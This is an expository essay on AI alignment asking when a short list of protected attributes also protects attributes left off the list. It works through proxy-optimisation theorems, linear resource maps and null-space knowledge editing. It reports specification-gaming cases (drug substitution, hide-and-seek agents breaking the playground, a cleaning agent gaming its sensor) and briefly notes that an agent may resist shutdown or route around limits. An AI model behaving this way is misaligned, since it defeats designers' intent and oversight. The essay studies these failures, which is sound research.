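# When protecting a few attributes fixes all the others: the spanning condition and whether the world meets it

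## Attributes, resources and lists of things an agent must not change

Designers of artificial agents, meaning programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, often pair the goal with a list of things the agent must not change. An agent that runs a coastal district might be told to raise factory output while keeping fish stocks and hospital service at their present level. People in the district also care about many things that are not on the list, such as beaches fit for bathing. The practical question is when an agent that respects the list will also protect those things.

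Whether a list of things an agent must not change also protects things left off the list depends on what the listed and unlisted things need. If fish and bathers both need clean water and nothing else, an agent that keeps fish stocks steady can do little to spoil the beaches. An *attribute* is a measurable feature of the world that people care about, such as fish stocks. The agent must keep each *protected* attribute at its present value and increase the *goal* attribute. An *omitted* attribute is one that is neither protected nor the goal.

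### Why designers write lists, and how agents get round them

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) starts from the premise that engineering and cognitive limits prevent designers from writing down everything people value, correctly weighted. A designer who could do that would not need a list of things the agent must not change, but such a list is much easier to write. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) treats helpfulness and style as preferences that a system may trade against one another, but holds that privacy, legality and consent may have to work as hard constraints. The system first rules out every action that breaks a constraint and then picks the best of the rest, so no gain elsewhere can justify a breach.

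There is also a theoretical reason to give an agent more than a short goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy goal brings about catastrophe unless that goal is specified with an astronomical number of bits. With a modest number of bits, the agent can still improve on the present, but only if its designers limit its capabilities enough. A protected list adds a few bits to the specification, in the hope that, if well chosen, they will do much to prevent catastrophe.

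The standard worry about such lists is called the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from a website of explainers on mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose goal is human happiness. As the agent grows more capable, its best-scoring plan becomes giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the best plan becomes giving them cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and the best plan becomes giving people a new drug that isn't on it. If they ban the agent from giving people drugs, it can still build a separate machine that does so, pay people to do it, or run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each patch works until the agent's range of options widens again. This happens because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* notes, a behaviour that needs banning probably scored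 highly on the agent's own measure, and a similar behaviour will usually share most of what made it score highly.

Researchers have seen this in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by learning systems. In one, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a playground with movable walls and boxes. The hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, so the researchers fenced the playground and penalised leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes over the hiders' forts, and the hiders learned to push a ramp through the fence at a certain angle, removing it from the game. In another case, the experimenters took away the capacitors an engineer would normally use to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, and ran an evolutionary search without them. The search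 produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

Patching specific exploits sometimes works. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a cleaning agent that was trained to raise a sensor reading and found two ways to do so without cleaning. A penalty aimed at those two exploits removed them from the agent's final policy and recovered much of the real cleaning. This is consistent with the theory, because the problem Arbital describes depends on a rich domain, one with too many neighbouring options for anyone to check. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other move amounts to taking it. A small grid is much closer to noughts and crosses than to a coastal district.

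Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the article that he largely agreed but doubted that anyone sensible would build a system of the form "maximise this, minus a penalty for that". He thought such designs were doomed for many reasons. That is a fair verdict on penalties for particular *methods*. A list of protected attributes is a stronger tool because it restricts the state of the world instead. A ban on heroin still allows cocaine, but a requirement that fish stocks stay level applies to every method of killing fish. The agent can still make any change that leaves each listed attribute where it was. Whether such changes exist, and how they affect everything else, depends on how the world's attributes are connected, which takes a model to work out.

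### What happens to attributes that a goal leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of many variables, with an objective that depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of this.

In this model, the world has *L* attributes, and a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), with higher numbers better. Human utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Every feasible state must keep each attribute *i* at or above a lower bound *b*ᵢ and satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that also rises whenever any attribute rises. One can read *C* as the resources needed to maintain a state minus the fixed amount available. Once all of them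 are in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

The designer gives the agent a proxy goal that mentions only *J* of the *L* attributes and rises with each one it mentions. The agent then moves the world continuously through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows. The model includes no other assumptions about the route.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community). Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If each attribute has a lower bound of zero, the best feasible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality is highest when those two are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of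 about 14.1. If a site began at 4, 4, 5 and 5, maximizing the proxy would raise the proxy score from 8 to about 14.1 and lower utility from 18 to about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever pair of attributes the proxy includes.

Theorem 1 generalises the last part of this. For any continuous, strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than *L* attributes, if the state of the world converges to some point *s**, then every unmentioned attribute sits at its lower bound there. The proof is an exchange argument:

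1. Suppose the process has settled at *s** and some unmentioned attribute *k* is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower *k* slightly. Since *C* rises with every attribute, *C* now falls, and this opens some slack in the budget.
3. Use the slack to raise a mentioned attribute *j*. Since *C* is continuous, a small enough rise keeps the state feasible.
4. The proxy ignores the loss in *k* and counts the gain in *j*, so the new state scores higher than *s**. But *s** was supposed to be where the proxy reached its maximum, so no such *k* exists.

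The agent in this argument has no grudge against attribute *k*. It takes from *k* because *k* has something it can use.

The result is narrower than it sounds. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's remark holds when an agent need only bring its variables to some ordinary value. Theorem 1 avoids that difficulty by assuming that more of a mentioned attribute always scores higher. The theorem also doesn't establish harm by itself, as its authors point out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a small example with two features, *x* and *y*, where utility is *x* + *y*, neither can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20. An agent that maximises *x* alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. If the world began at (3, 3), utility has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If it began at (2, 2), utility has risen slightly, from 4 to about 4.25,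 and only the lower bound of zero stopped the agent from reducing *y* further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is about the size of the loss. Roughly, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the attributes' lower bounds are low enough and no one can push the world indefinitely far in any direction without making it infeasible or bad. Neth objects that the bounds may not be low, and that the condition excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes the more modest condition that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. That seems the right condition for someone drawing up a list. For example, a district with no hospital service is worse than the present one, almost regardless of what its factories produce.

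Including an attribute in an agent's goal does not protect it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose goal rises with every attribute that people care about but weighs them differently than people do. Such an agent ends up at a point where no attribute can rise unless another falls, and for any such point, however bad, some goal of this kind leads close to it. In their example, a restaurant agent values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

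Actual protection works if it is complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the agent must hold every attribute the proxy leaves out at its starting value, each gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility, because nothing else has changed. They concede that this requires the agent to avoid affecting a large and presumably unknown set of attributes. If the list of protected attributes is incomplete, the exchange argument still applies to the missing ones, at least in this model.

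### Resources beneath the attributes

In step 2 of the proof, the agent lowers attribute *k* and leaves every other attribute unchanged. This is always possible in a world that consists of attributes and a budget, but often impossible in a real district. For example, an agent cannot easily ruin the bathing water without harming the fish, because both depend on the same sea.

Economists who study how one party sets incentives for another have long allowed for links of this sort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in that tradition, distinguishes substitute tasks, where effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other, from complementary tasks, where it lowers that cost. The alignment papers come close to naming the source of these links. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the original paper,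 describes "resources" that the agent frees by lowering unmentioned attributes and spends on the proxy, but it keeps the word in quotation marks and has no variable for it. Cross and colleagues go further by making each attribute a function of an underlying state of the world, though they leave the form of that function almost entirely open.

The simplest way to fill it in is with weighted sums. Call an underlying quantity on which attributes depend a *resource*, and write the amounts of all the resources as a *vector* *r*, which is just an ordered list of numbers. Write the attributes as a vector *s*. Then

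*s* = *A* *r*,

where the matrix *A*, a rectangular table of numbers, is the *resource map*. Each row of *A* belongs to one attribute and records how much that attribute depends on each resource. Real attributes often respond to resources along curves, so the straight-line version is a simplification, most trustworthy for small changes.

Suppose the district has only two resources, water quality and staff hours, and take some invented numbers for the map:

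| Attribute | Water quality | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stocks | 2 | 0 |
| Bathing beaches | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital service | 1 | 3 |

With water quality at 10 and staff hours at 5, fish stocks are 2 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 20. The beaches score 10, and hospital service, which needs clean water as well as nurses, scores 10 + 15 = 25.

We can draw the table on graph paper, with east meaning cleaner water and north meaning more staff hours. The present state is a point, and each row of the table is an arrow. The arrow for fish stocks goes two squares east, the arrow for the beaches goes one square east, and the arrow for the hospital goes one square east and three north. An attribute rises fastest when the resources move in the direction of its arrow, and stays the same when they move at right angles to it.

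A *weighted sum* of arrows is the result of stretching, shrinking or reversing each arrow and laying them end to end. The *span* of a set of rows is everything their weighted sums can reach. The fish and beach arrows reach only points on the east–west line, because neither has a northward part. Adding the hospital arrow extends the span to the whole sheet, since the hospital arrow minus half the fish arrow points due north. The *rank* of a set of rows is the number of independent rows in it, which is also the dimension of their span. The fish and beach rows together have rank 1, the dimension of a line, because the beach row is half the fish row. The fish and hospital rows have rank 2.

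A *free direction* is a change in resources that leaves every protected attribute unchanged. It is a vector in the *null space* of the protected rows, which on the graph paper is a movement at right angles to all of their arrows. The number of independent free directions equals the number of resources minus the rank of the protected rows. A list of fish stocks and beaches has two entries but rank one, so it leaves one free direction, due north or south, and the agent can change staff hours freely. A list of fish stocks and hospital service has rank two and leaves no free direction.

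Engineers already use free directions on purpose. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions methods for correcting a trained model that confine each edit to a null space, so that the correction doesn't disturb the knowledge that engineers want to preserve. The district's agent can also use free directions, but in a way that does harm. Suppose the list protects only hospital service. The agent lets water quality drop from 10 to 7 and raises staff hours from 5 to 6. Hospital service stays at 7 + 18 = 25, but fish stocks fall from 20 to 14 and the beaches from 10 to 7.

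## The condition under which protected attributes fix the omitted ones

One gap in its list of protected attributes was enough to let the agent foul the water while holding hospital service at 25. Adding fish stocks to the list would close that gap and also protect the beaches, which nobody listed. A larger district, again with invented numbers, shows how far this protection of unlisted attributes extends. It has four resources: water quality *q*, grid capacity *e*, the hours *h* that staff work in public services, and the ore *m* that reaches the factories.

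| Attribute | *q* | *e* | *h* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stocks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Child health | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital service | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Schooling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Factory output | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Factory output is the agent's goal, and the residents care about the other five attributes. Output falls as *h* rises because hours spent in wards or classrooms are unavailable for factory work. If the district starts with *q* = 10, *e* = 8, *h* = 6 and *m* = 20, then fish stocks are 10, lighting 8, child health 28, hospital service 14, schooling 6 and factory output 14.

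Suppose the list protects fish stocks and lighting. The agent then cannot alter *q* or *e*. Child health equals twice the fish stocks plus the lighting, so it stays at 28 whatever the agent does. But neither protected attribute depends on *h*. The agent moves all six staff hours into the factories, which raises output from 14 to 20. Hospital service falls from 14 to 8 and schooling falls to zero, while fish stocks and lighting do not change.

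Adding schooling to the list prevents this. Now *h* cannot change, and neither can hospital service, which equals lighting plus schooling. Three entries fix all five attributes, and the agent can still raise output by bringing in more ore.

### Three tests that give the same answer

Let *d* be a change in resources. Multiplying an attribute's row by *d* gives the change in that attribute, just as multiplying it by *r* gives the attribute's value. For example, removing one staff hour is *d* = (0, 0, −1, 0), which lowers hospital service by 1 and doesn't change fish stocks. These changes are the same from any starting point because *s* = *Ar* has the same slope everywhere.

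Stack the protected rows in a matrix *P*. An agent that respects the list can make only those changes for which *Pd* = 0, and these are the free directions. An omitted attribute with row *o* is safe if *od* = 0 for every one of them. This *free-direction test* simply spells out what safety means, and applying it one change at a time would take forever. Two other tests always agree with it and need only a short calculation:

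- The *span test* asks whether *o* is a weighted sum of the protected rows.
- The *rank test* asks whether the protected rows keep the same rank when *o* joins them.

When fish stocks and lighting are protected, child health passes both tests. Its row is 2 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0, 0), and adding it to the other two rows leaves the rank at two. Hospital service fails both tests, because no weighted sum of the fish and lighting rows has a nonzero entry in the *h* column, and adding its row to those two raises the rank to three.

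When several attributes are omitted, each of their rows has to pass. The matrix *O* contains these rows. They all pass the span test if *O* = *KP* for some matrix of weights *K*, and they all pass the rank test if appending the rows of *O* to *P* leaves the rank unchanged.

None of this is new mathematics. Statisticians know the span test as estimability. The manual of SAS, a statistics package, treats a combination of unknown quantities as estimable when its coefficients are a weighted sum of the rows that link the unknowns to the data. In the district's notation, its mechanical check is

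*o*(*P*ᵀ*P*)⁻(*P*ᵀ*P*) = *o*,

where the raised minus sign marks a generalised inverse, a substitute for division that exists for every matrix. Multiplying by the bracketed matrices leaves a row unchanged if it lies in the span of the protected rows, and alters it otherwise. The manual also points out that estimability has nothing to do with the values the unknowns happen to take. Likewise, whether a protected list works depends on the resource map alone and not on how clean the water is today. Control theorists have a use for the rank test as well: Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, apply it to whether a set of sensors determines a quantity that nobody measures.

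### Why the tests agree

PlanetMath's *spanning sets of dual space* shows in one line that the spanning condition is sufficient. Suppose the omitted row is *o* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the *p*'s are the protected rows and the *w*'s are weights. Along a free direction *d*, every *p*ᵢ*d* is zero, so their weighted sum *od* is also zero and the omitted attribute does not change.

The other direction is harder, because it has to produce the weights. Suppose that no free direction moves the omitted attribute. Why should its row be a weighted sum of the protected rows, and not something more complicated? ProofWiki's *Condition for Linear Dependence of Linear Functionals in terms of Kernel/Proof 1* finds the weights by a method that also explains what they mean. In terms of resources, the argument runs as follows:

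1. Look for a protected attribute that cannot move while the other protected attributes stay still. It adds nothing to the list, so strike it off and give it a weight of zero. The free directions remain the same. Repeat until there are no such attributes left.
2. For each remaining protected attribute *i*, there is now some change in resources that moves it and leaves the other protected attributes alone. Scale that change so that it raises attribute *i* by exactly one unit, and call it *v*ᵢ.
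3. Take any change *d* at all. It moves each protected attribute *i* by *p*ᵢ*d* units. Subtract *p*ᵢ*d* copies of *v*ᵢ from *d*, for every *i*. What is left over moves no protected attribute, so it is a free direction.
4. By assumption, the leftover does not move the omitted attribute either. So *d* moves the omitted attribute exactly as much as the subtracted part does, which is (*p*₁*d*)(*ov*₁) + … + (*p*ₙ*d*)(*ov*ₙ).
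5. This holds for every *d*, so *o* is the sum of the protected rows with weights *ov*₁, …, *ov*ₙ.

Each weight is how much the omitted attribute changes when one protected attribute rises by one unit and the other protected attributes stay fixed. If child health rises by two when fish stocks rise by one and lighting stays fixed, the weight on fish stocks in the row for child health is two. The argument doesn't depend on the number of resources. According to PlanetMath, the theorem holds even in infinite-dimensional spaces, so a designer doesn't have to assume that the world has finitely many resources, though the list of protected attributes must be finite.

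The rank test works because the rank of a set of rows is the dimension of their span. Adding *o* to the protected rows leaves the rank unchanged if *o* is already in their span and raises it by one if it isn't.

A failed test also gives a direction in which the agent can change the omitted attribute. The vector *o* is the sum of a part in the span of the protected rows and a remainder *u* at right angles to all of them. A step along *u* leaves every protected attribute unchanged and raises the omitted attribute by *u* · *u*, the squared length of *u*, which is positive whenever *u* is nonzero. A step the other way lowers the attribute by the same amount. For hospital service, with fish stocks and lighting protected, *u* is (0, 0, 1, 0), and a step backwards along it removes staff hours.

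The argument also makes an assumption about the world, that the agent can move at least a little way along each free direction. If nurses refuse to work in factories and no one can make them, hospital service may be safe even though its row fails the test. In this model, passing the test is enough for safety, but failing it proves danger only if the agent is capable enough to make the change. It would be unwise to rely on an agent's inability to do so as agents become more capable, for the same reason that bans on particular methods tend to fail.

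### The shortest list that works

Let *V* be the matrix whose rows represent the *valued* attributes, meaning everything people care about apart from the goal. A list is sufficient if the span of its rows contains every row of *V*. The rows of *V* span a space whose dimension is the rank of *V*, so a sufficient list must have at least that many members.

A list of exactly that length can always be built by going through the valued attributes in any order and adding each one only if its row is not a weighted sum of the rows already on the list. Each addition raises the list's rank by one, so the list stops growing when it reaches the rank of *V*. Every skipped attribute lies in the list's span.

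In the district, *V* has five rows and rank three. Of the ten ways to choose three of the five attributes, eight fix the other two. Child health, hospital service and schooling are one such set, even though none of them measures the water or the grid directly. The two sets that fail are fish stocks, lighting and child health, which leaves *h* free, and lighting, hospital service and schooling, which leaves *q* free. In both, two of the attributes already determine the third.

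If residents cared about a thousand further attributes that all depended linearly on *q*, *e* and *h*, a list of three protected attributes would still be enough. This is the most attractive feature of the result, since nobody would have to name the further attributes or even think of them.

But suppose the district also has an old town whose buildings need a kind of stonework that nothing else in the district uses. The rank of *V* rises to four, and every sufficient list must include the old town, since no combination of other attributes depends on stonework. A hundred such attributes, each with its own unique need, would require a hundred more entries. The rank cannot exceed the number of valued attributes or the number of resources they depend on, and it would normally equal the smaller of the two if the rows were unrelated. A list much shorter than a full list of human concerns is sufficient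 only if many of those concerns depend on few resources.

The complete protection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe needs an entry for every attribute the goal omits. Under the span condition, fewer entries give the same protection when the rows overlap. The condition would not reduce the number of entries in their model, because an agent there can lower any attribute without changing the rest, so each attribute in effect has a row independent of all the others.

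### What protection costs the goal

Everything proved about omitted attributes also applies to the goal. If the goal's row *g* lies in the span of the protected rows, the goal cannot change while the protected attributes stay fixed, and the agent can do nothing useful. Protecting the district's fish stocks, lighting and schooling still allows factory output to rise because the row for output, (0, 0, −1, 1), has a nonzero entry for ore, while every protected row has a zero there. If the factories needed no ore and output depended on −*h* alone, its row would be the schooling row with the sign reversed. The agent could then raise output only by cutting schooling, so protecting schooling would prevent it from raising output at all.

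A good list therefore has to span what the omitted attributes depend on without spanning the goal *g*. No such list exists if *g* is a weighted sum of the rows of *V*, because any list that protects everything spans those rows and so fixes the goal too. If *g* is not such a sum, the shortest list built from the valued attributes works, because it spans the rows of *V* and nothing more. Adding further attributes as a precaution can make the list too restrictive. If the designer added ore deliveries to the district's list, for example, it would span the whole four-resource space, and the agent could not change anything, whatever its goal.

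The district's good outcome depends on residents not caring where the ore comes from. Suppose they also value the hillside above the mine, and that its condition is −*m*. Now *V* has rank four, the same as the number of resources. Factory output, *m* − *h*, equals minus the hillside minus schooling, so the agent cannot raise output under any list that protects everything the residents value. To get more output, the residents have to accept some damage to the hillside or some loss of schooling. This becomes more likely as people care about more things, and real factories seldom run on resources that nothing else depends on.

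Protecting attributes can slow progress toward the goal without stopping it. We can split *g*, as we did *o*, into a part inside the span of the protected rows and a remainder at right angles to them. The remainder is the direction in which the goal rises fastest while the protected attributes stay fixed, and its length is the rate at which the goal rises per unit of resource change in that direction. With nothing protected, output rises fastest when ore increases and staff hours fall, at a rate of √2 (about 1.41). With fish stocks, lighting and schooling protected, the remainder is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the rate is 1. These rates depend on the units used to measure each resource, but a remainder of zero stays zero in any units.

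Freezing every valued attribute at its present level also prevents the agent from making trades that people would welcome. A town with too many streetlights and too few teachers would have to stay that way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a way around this for their model. In each round, the designers release the attributes with the highest and lowest *sensitivity* and hold the rest constant. An attribute's sensitivity is the gain in utility from raising it, divided by the amount of the shared budget this uses. The agent then moves resources from the lower-sensitivity attribute to the higher-sensitivity one. The process converges to the best feasible state if people's utility has diminishing returns, the budget needed to raise each attribute doesn't fall as the attribute grows, and the designers keep updating the pair.

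That procedure assumes that two attributes can change once they are released, but in the district they may not be able to. Suppose the designers release schooling and factory output so that the agent can trade one for the other. Lighting and hospital service are still held fixed, and together they fix *h*, so schooling cannot change. The designers would have to release hospital service as well. Releasing lighting instead would not help, because fish stocks and child health would still fix *e*, and hospital service would then fix *h*. The designers would need the resource map to know this.

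### The same conflict inside language models

Engineers who edit language models face this conflict in a setting where they can compute the span. *Knowledge editing* means changing a particular fact stored in a model, such as the name of a head of state, without retraining the model or disturbing the other facts it stores. A common approach treats one layer of the model as a matrix *W* that maps a *key*, a vector representing the subject of a fact, to an output that encodes the fact. An edit adds a matrix Δ to *W*, which changes the output for any key *k* by Δ*k*. This has the same form as *s* = *Ar*: the weights are the resources, the output for each key is an attribute, and the key is that attribute's row. *AlphaEdit* (2024) projects each edit onto the null space of the keys whose outputs the engineers want to preserve, so in principle the edit changes the weights only along free directions.

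*SPACE-LoRA* (2026) applies a similar projection to a small trainable addition that teaches an existing model new tasks. Removing every component of the addition that acts on a protected set of directions makes its response exactly zero for any input in the span of those directions, including inputs that weren't used to choose them. The projection guarantees this without a penalty term or approximation. However, the guarantee applies to one linear module at a time, and a whole language model is far from linear.

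A language model stores many facts, and *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the matrix built from the preserved keys typically has full rank. The keys then span the whole space, so an editor that protected all of them exactly could not change anything. In practice, null-space editors measure how strongly the preserved keys occupy each direction and treat any direction below a small threshold, such as 0.02, as if it were empty.

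These directions are not really empty, so each edit disturbs the preserved knowledge a little. Liu and colleagues measured this disturbance over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. It grew as the edits accumulated and often exceeded the disturbance from MEMIT, an older editor that penalises changes to preserved knowledge but doesn't forbid them. Their own editor keeps the projection, restores the penalty, and also protects the results of earlier edits. It still worked after 10,000 edits, by which point existing editors had typically ruined the model.

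*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that *AlphaEdit*'s projection removes only the few dozen directions above the default threshold, a tiny fraction of the total. Switching the projection off made little difference to the success of the edits or to how well they spared neighbouring facts. Most of the benefit came from a separate term that keeps every edit small. *AlphaEdit*'s good results are therefore poor evidence that protecting a span of directions preserved the model's knowledge.

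Yang and colleagues then lowered the threshold, so that the projection protected more directions. This preserved unrelated facts better, but the edits succeeded much less often and carried over less well to rephrased questions, because the protected directions also contained what the edits needed. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise explains that projection weakens an edit most when the key for the new fact shares a large component with the directions that existing knowledge occupies. In the district's terms, most of *g* lies inside the span and the remainder is short.

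Instead of forbidding directions, Yang and colleagues let their editor change any weight, but penalise changes more heavily for weights to which the model's predictions are more sensitive. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, their editor scored 75.7 out of 100 for leaving neighbouring facts alone, against 73.3 for *AlphaEdit*, and both made nearly every edit successfully. When the researchers made the penalty uniform, the score for neighbouring facts fell to 72.2 and the edits succeeded as often as before. Basing the penalty on sensitivity therefore improved protection modestly, with almost no loss of successful edits, in a case where exact protection would have allowed no edits at all.

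## Why a short list fails when attributes compete for the same resources

Attributes that all draw on one budget are the worst case for a short list, even though a short list works when many attributes depend on few resources. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute in effect has an independent row, so the only list that passes the span test contains every attribute outside the goal.

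### A partial list leaves a smaller version of the same problem

If the agent must hold some attributes at their present values, those values become constants in the budget function. The resulting function of the other attributes is still continuous and still rises whenever any of them rises. The agent therefore faces the same kind of problem with fewer attributes, and Theorem 1 applies again. If the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Protecting some attributes does not block the exchange argument, which requires only one omitted attribute to lower and one goal attribute to raise.

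The recommender system shows how much a partial list still achieves. As before, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can sum to at most 100. Revenue starts at 3 and engagement, diversity and well-being start at 5 each, so utility starts at 18. The agent's goal is revenue alone.

| Protected attributes | Final revenue | Attributes that end at zero | Final utility | Change from the start |
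|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Engagement, diversity, well-being | 10 | −8 |
| Engagement | 8.7 | Diversity, well-being | 13.7 | −4.3 |
| Engagement, diversity | 7.1 | Well-being | 17.1 | −0.9 |
| Engagement, diversity, well-being | 5 | None | 20 | +2 |

Each attribute added to the list reduces the loss, but only the full list leaves people better off than at the start. That gain is possible because part of the budget was unused. The squares initially sum to 84, so the agent can raise revenue from 3 to 5 without lowering the other attributes. If all four attributes had started at 5, the agent could not have raised revenue at all under the full list.

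Neth measures the loss from using a proxy as the gap between the best feasible utility and the utility the agent ends with. Finding and pursuing people's true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than that gap. We can value each entry on a list the same way. Protecting engagement gains about 3.7 units of utility, adding diversity gains another 3.4, and adding well-being another 2.9. A designer who finds well-being hard to measure might reasonably stop after the first two, which provide most of the benefit, but the resulting system would still be worse than the original.

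The designer might not notice the problem for a while. With engagement and diversity protected, an agent that wastes nothing first uses up the idle budget, which raises utility from 18 to 20. It then trades well-being for revenue. Utility is back at 18 when revenue reaches 7 and well-being has fallen to 1, and it drops below its starting level only after that. Neth suggests letting an agent pursue its proxy until things start to get worse and then switching it off, which would capture the whole gain here. But someone has to notice the decline, which in this case comes from a loss of well-being, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe well-being as extremely hard to measure. Neth adds that the effects may arrive late, that unrelated events may push utility down at the same time, and that an agent may resist being switched off.

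### Rival and shared resources

The recommender's budget represents users' limited attention and screen space. A slot that shows an advertisement cannot also show a post by an unfamiliar writer. Such a resource is *rival*, meaning that one attribute's share is unavailable to the others. Clean seawater is a *shared* resource, because fish and bathers can both benefit from it without leaving less for each other.

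Suppose instead that well-being needs no attention or screen space of its own and equals the average of engagement and diversity, because people feel well when they have good conversations and a varied feed. Well-being no longer uses any of the budget, so let the squares of the other three attributes sum to at most 75. The recommender starts as before, with revenue at 3, the other attributes at 5 and utility at 18.

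Protecting engagement and diversity is now enough. Revenue rises to 5, well-being stays at 5 because the agent cannot change it, and utility reaches 20. Well-being passes the span test because its row is half the engagement row plus half the diversity row, so nobody has to measure it or even think of it. The exchange argument fails at its first step, because the agent cannot lower well-being without changing engagement or diversity, and lowering it would free no budget.

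A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, complained that its results depend heavily on assumptions of strict increase. The reviewer was right, and the altered recommender shows what must be true of the world for those assumptions to hold. If the budget function rises with every attribute, and every combination within the budget is possible, then each attribute takes up resources of its own, and the agent can free them by reducing that attribute.

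The district's table wrongly gave hospital service and schooling a single column of staff hours, as if the same hour could staff both a ward and a classroom. Suppose instead that the wards and the classrooms each have six hours of their own, all taken from the factories. Hospital service is still 14 and schooling 6, but factory output is now 20 − 12 = 8. Protecting fish stocks, lighting and schooling no longer fixes hospital service, because the agent can still move the ward hours into the factories. When it does, factory output rises from 8 to 14 and hospital service falls from 14 to 8. The rows of the valued attributes now have rank four, so every sufficient list needs at least four entries.

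In general, a shared resource takes up one column of the resource map however many attributes use it. A rival resource, such as money, takes up one column for each use, because the agent can choose how to divide it. If a district funds a thousand programmes from one budget, protecting the total fixes one weighted sum of a thousand quantities and leaves 999 free directions. So the fact that everything depends on money is no reason to expect a short list to work.

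When the whole budget is in use, it ties the attributes together. In the original recommender, with engagement and diversity held at 5, the squares of revenue and well-being then sum to 50, so revenue determines well-being. This doesn't protect well-being, because the agent's goal is to raise revenue, and well-being can stay level only if revenue does too.

Many attributes need both shared and rival resources, and a resource can change from one kind to the other. River water is shared while it flows past a town and rival once farmers pump it onto their fields. A designer hoping for a short list would have to look at how each attribute uses a resource, not just which resource it uses.

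Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mainly study the rival case, in which a worker's costs depend only on the total effort spent on all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. Their example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, which the tests didn't measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents whose evaluations cover only some dimensions of quality.

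Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest remedies that don't involve listing everything that matters. One is to weaken the reward for a measured task, or even pay a fixed wage, when the tasks that compete with it are hard to measure. Another is to divide the work, so that one teacher teaches basic skills and another teaches higher-level thinking. In the district, the agent that runs the factories would have no say over hospital staffing, so it couldn't move ward hours into the factories even if hospital service weren't on its list. But a capable agent might get around this division by offering the nurses better pay.

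### How large the loss can be

The recommender's losses are modest because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*, which concerns the set of all states that are within the budget and have utility of at least *u*, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. For every *u*, this set must be bounded, meaning it doesn't extend forever in any direction, and must include its own edges.

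According to Theorem 2, Compactness holds if and only if leaving out an attribute can always be ruinous. More exactly, take any utility level *u*, any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute *k*. There is then some threshold such that, if the lower bound of *k* lies below it, pursuing the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower. The proof that Compactness leads to ruin is another exchange argument:

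1. Consider all the feasible states with utility of at least *u*. Because this set is compact, one of its members has the highest proxy score in the set. Call that state *t*.
2. Starting from *t*, lower *k* a little and spend the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy mentions. This is possible if the lower bound of *k* leaves enough room. The proxy score rises.
3. The new state scores higher than every state with utility of at least *u*, so its own utility must be below *u*.
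4. The agent's score approaches the highest score that any feasible state allows, so it eventually passes the score of *t*. From then on, utility is below *u*.

Neth's example with two features, *x* and *y*, illustrates this. The agent that maximised *x* finished with a utility of about 4.25 because *y* could not go below zero. If *y* can fall to −10, utility finishes at about −5.7, and if it can fall to −100, at about −95.7. Lowering *y* from 0 to −10 gains the agent less than a tenth of a unit of *x*. The recommender cannot illustrate this because squaring makes a well-being of −5 use as much budget as a well-being of 5.

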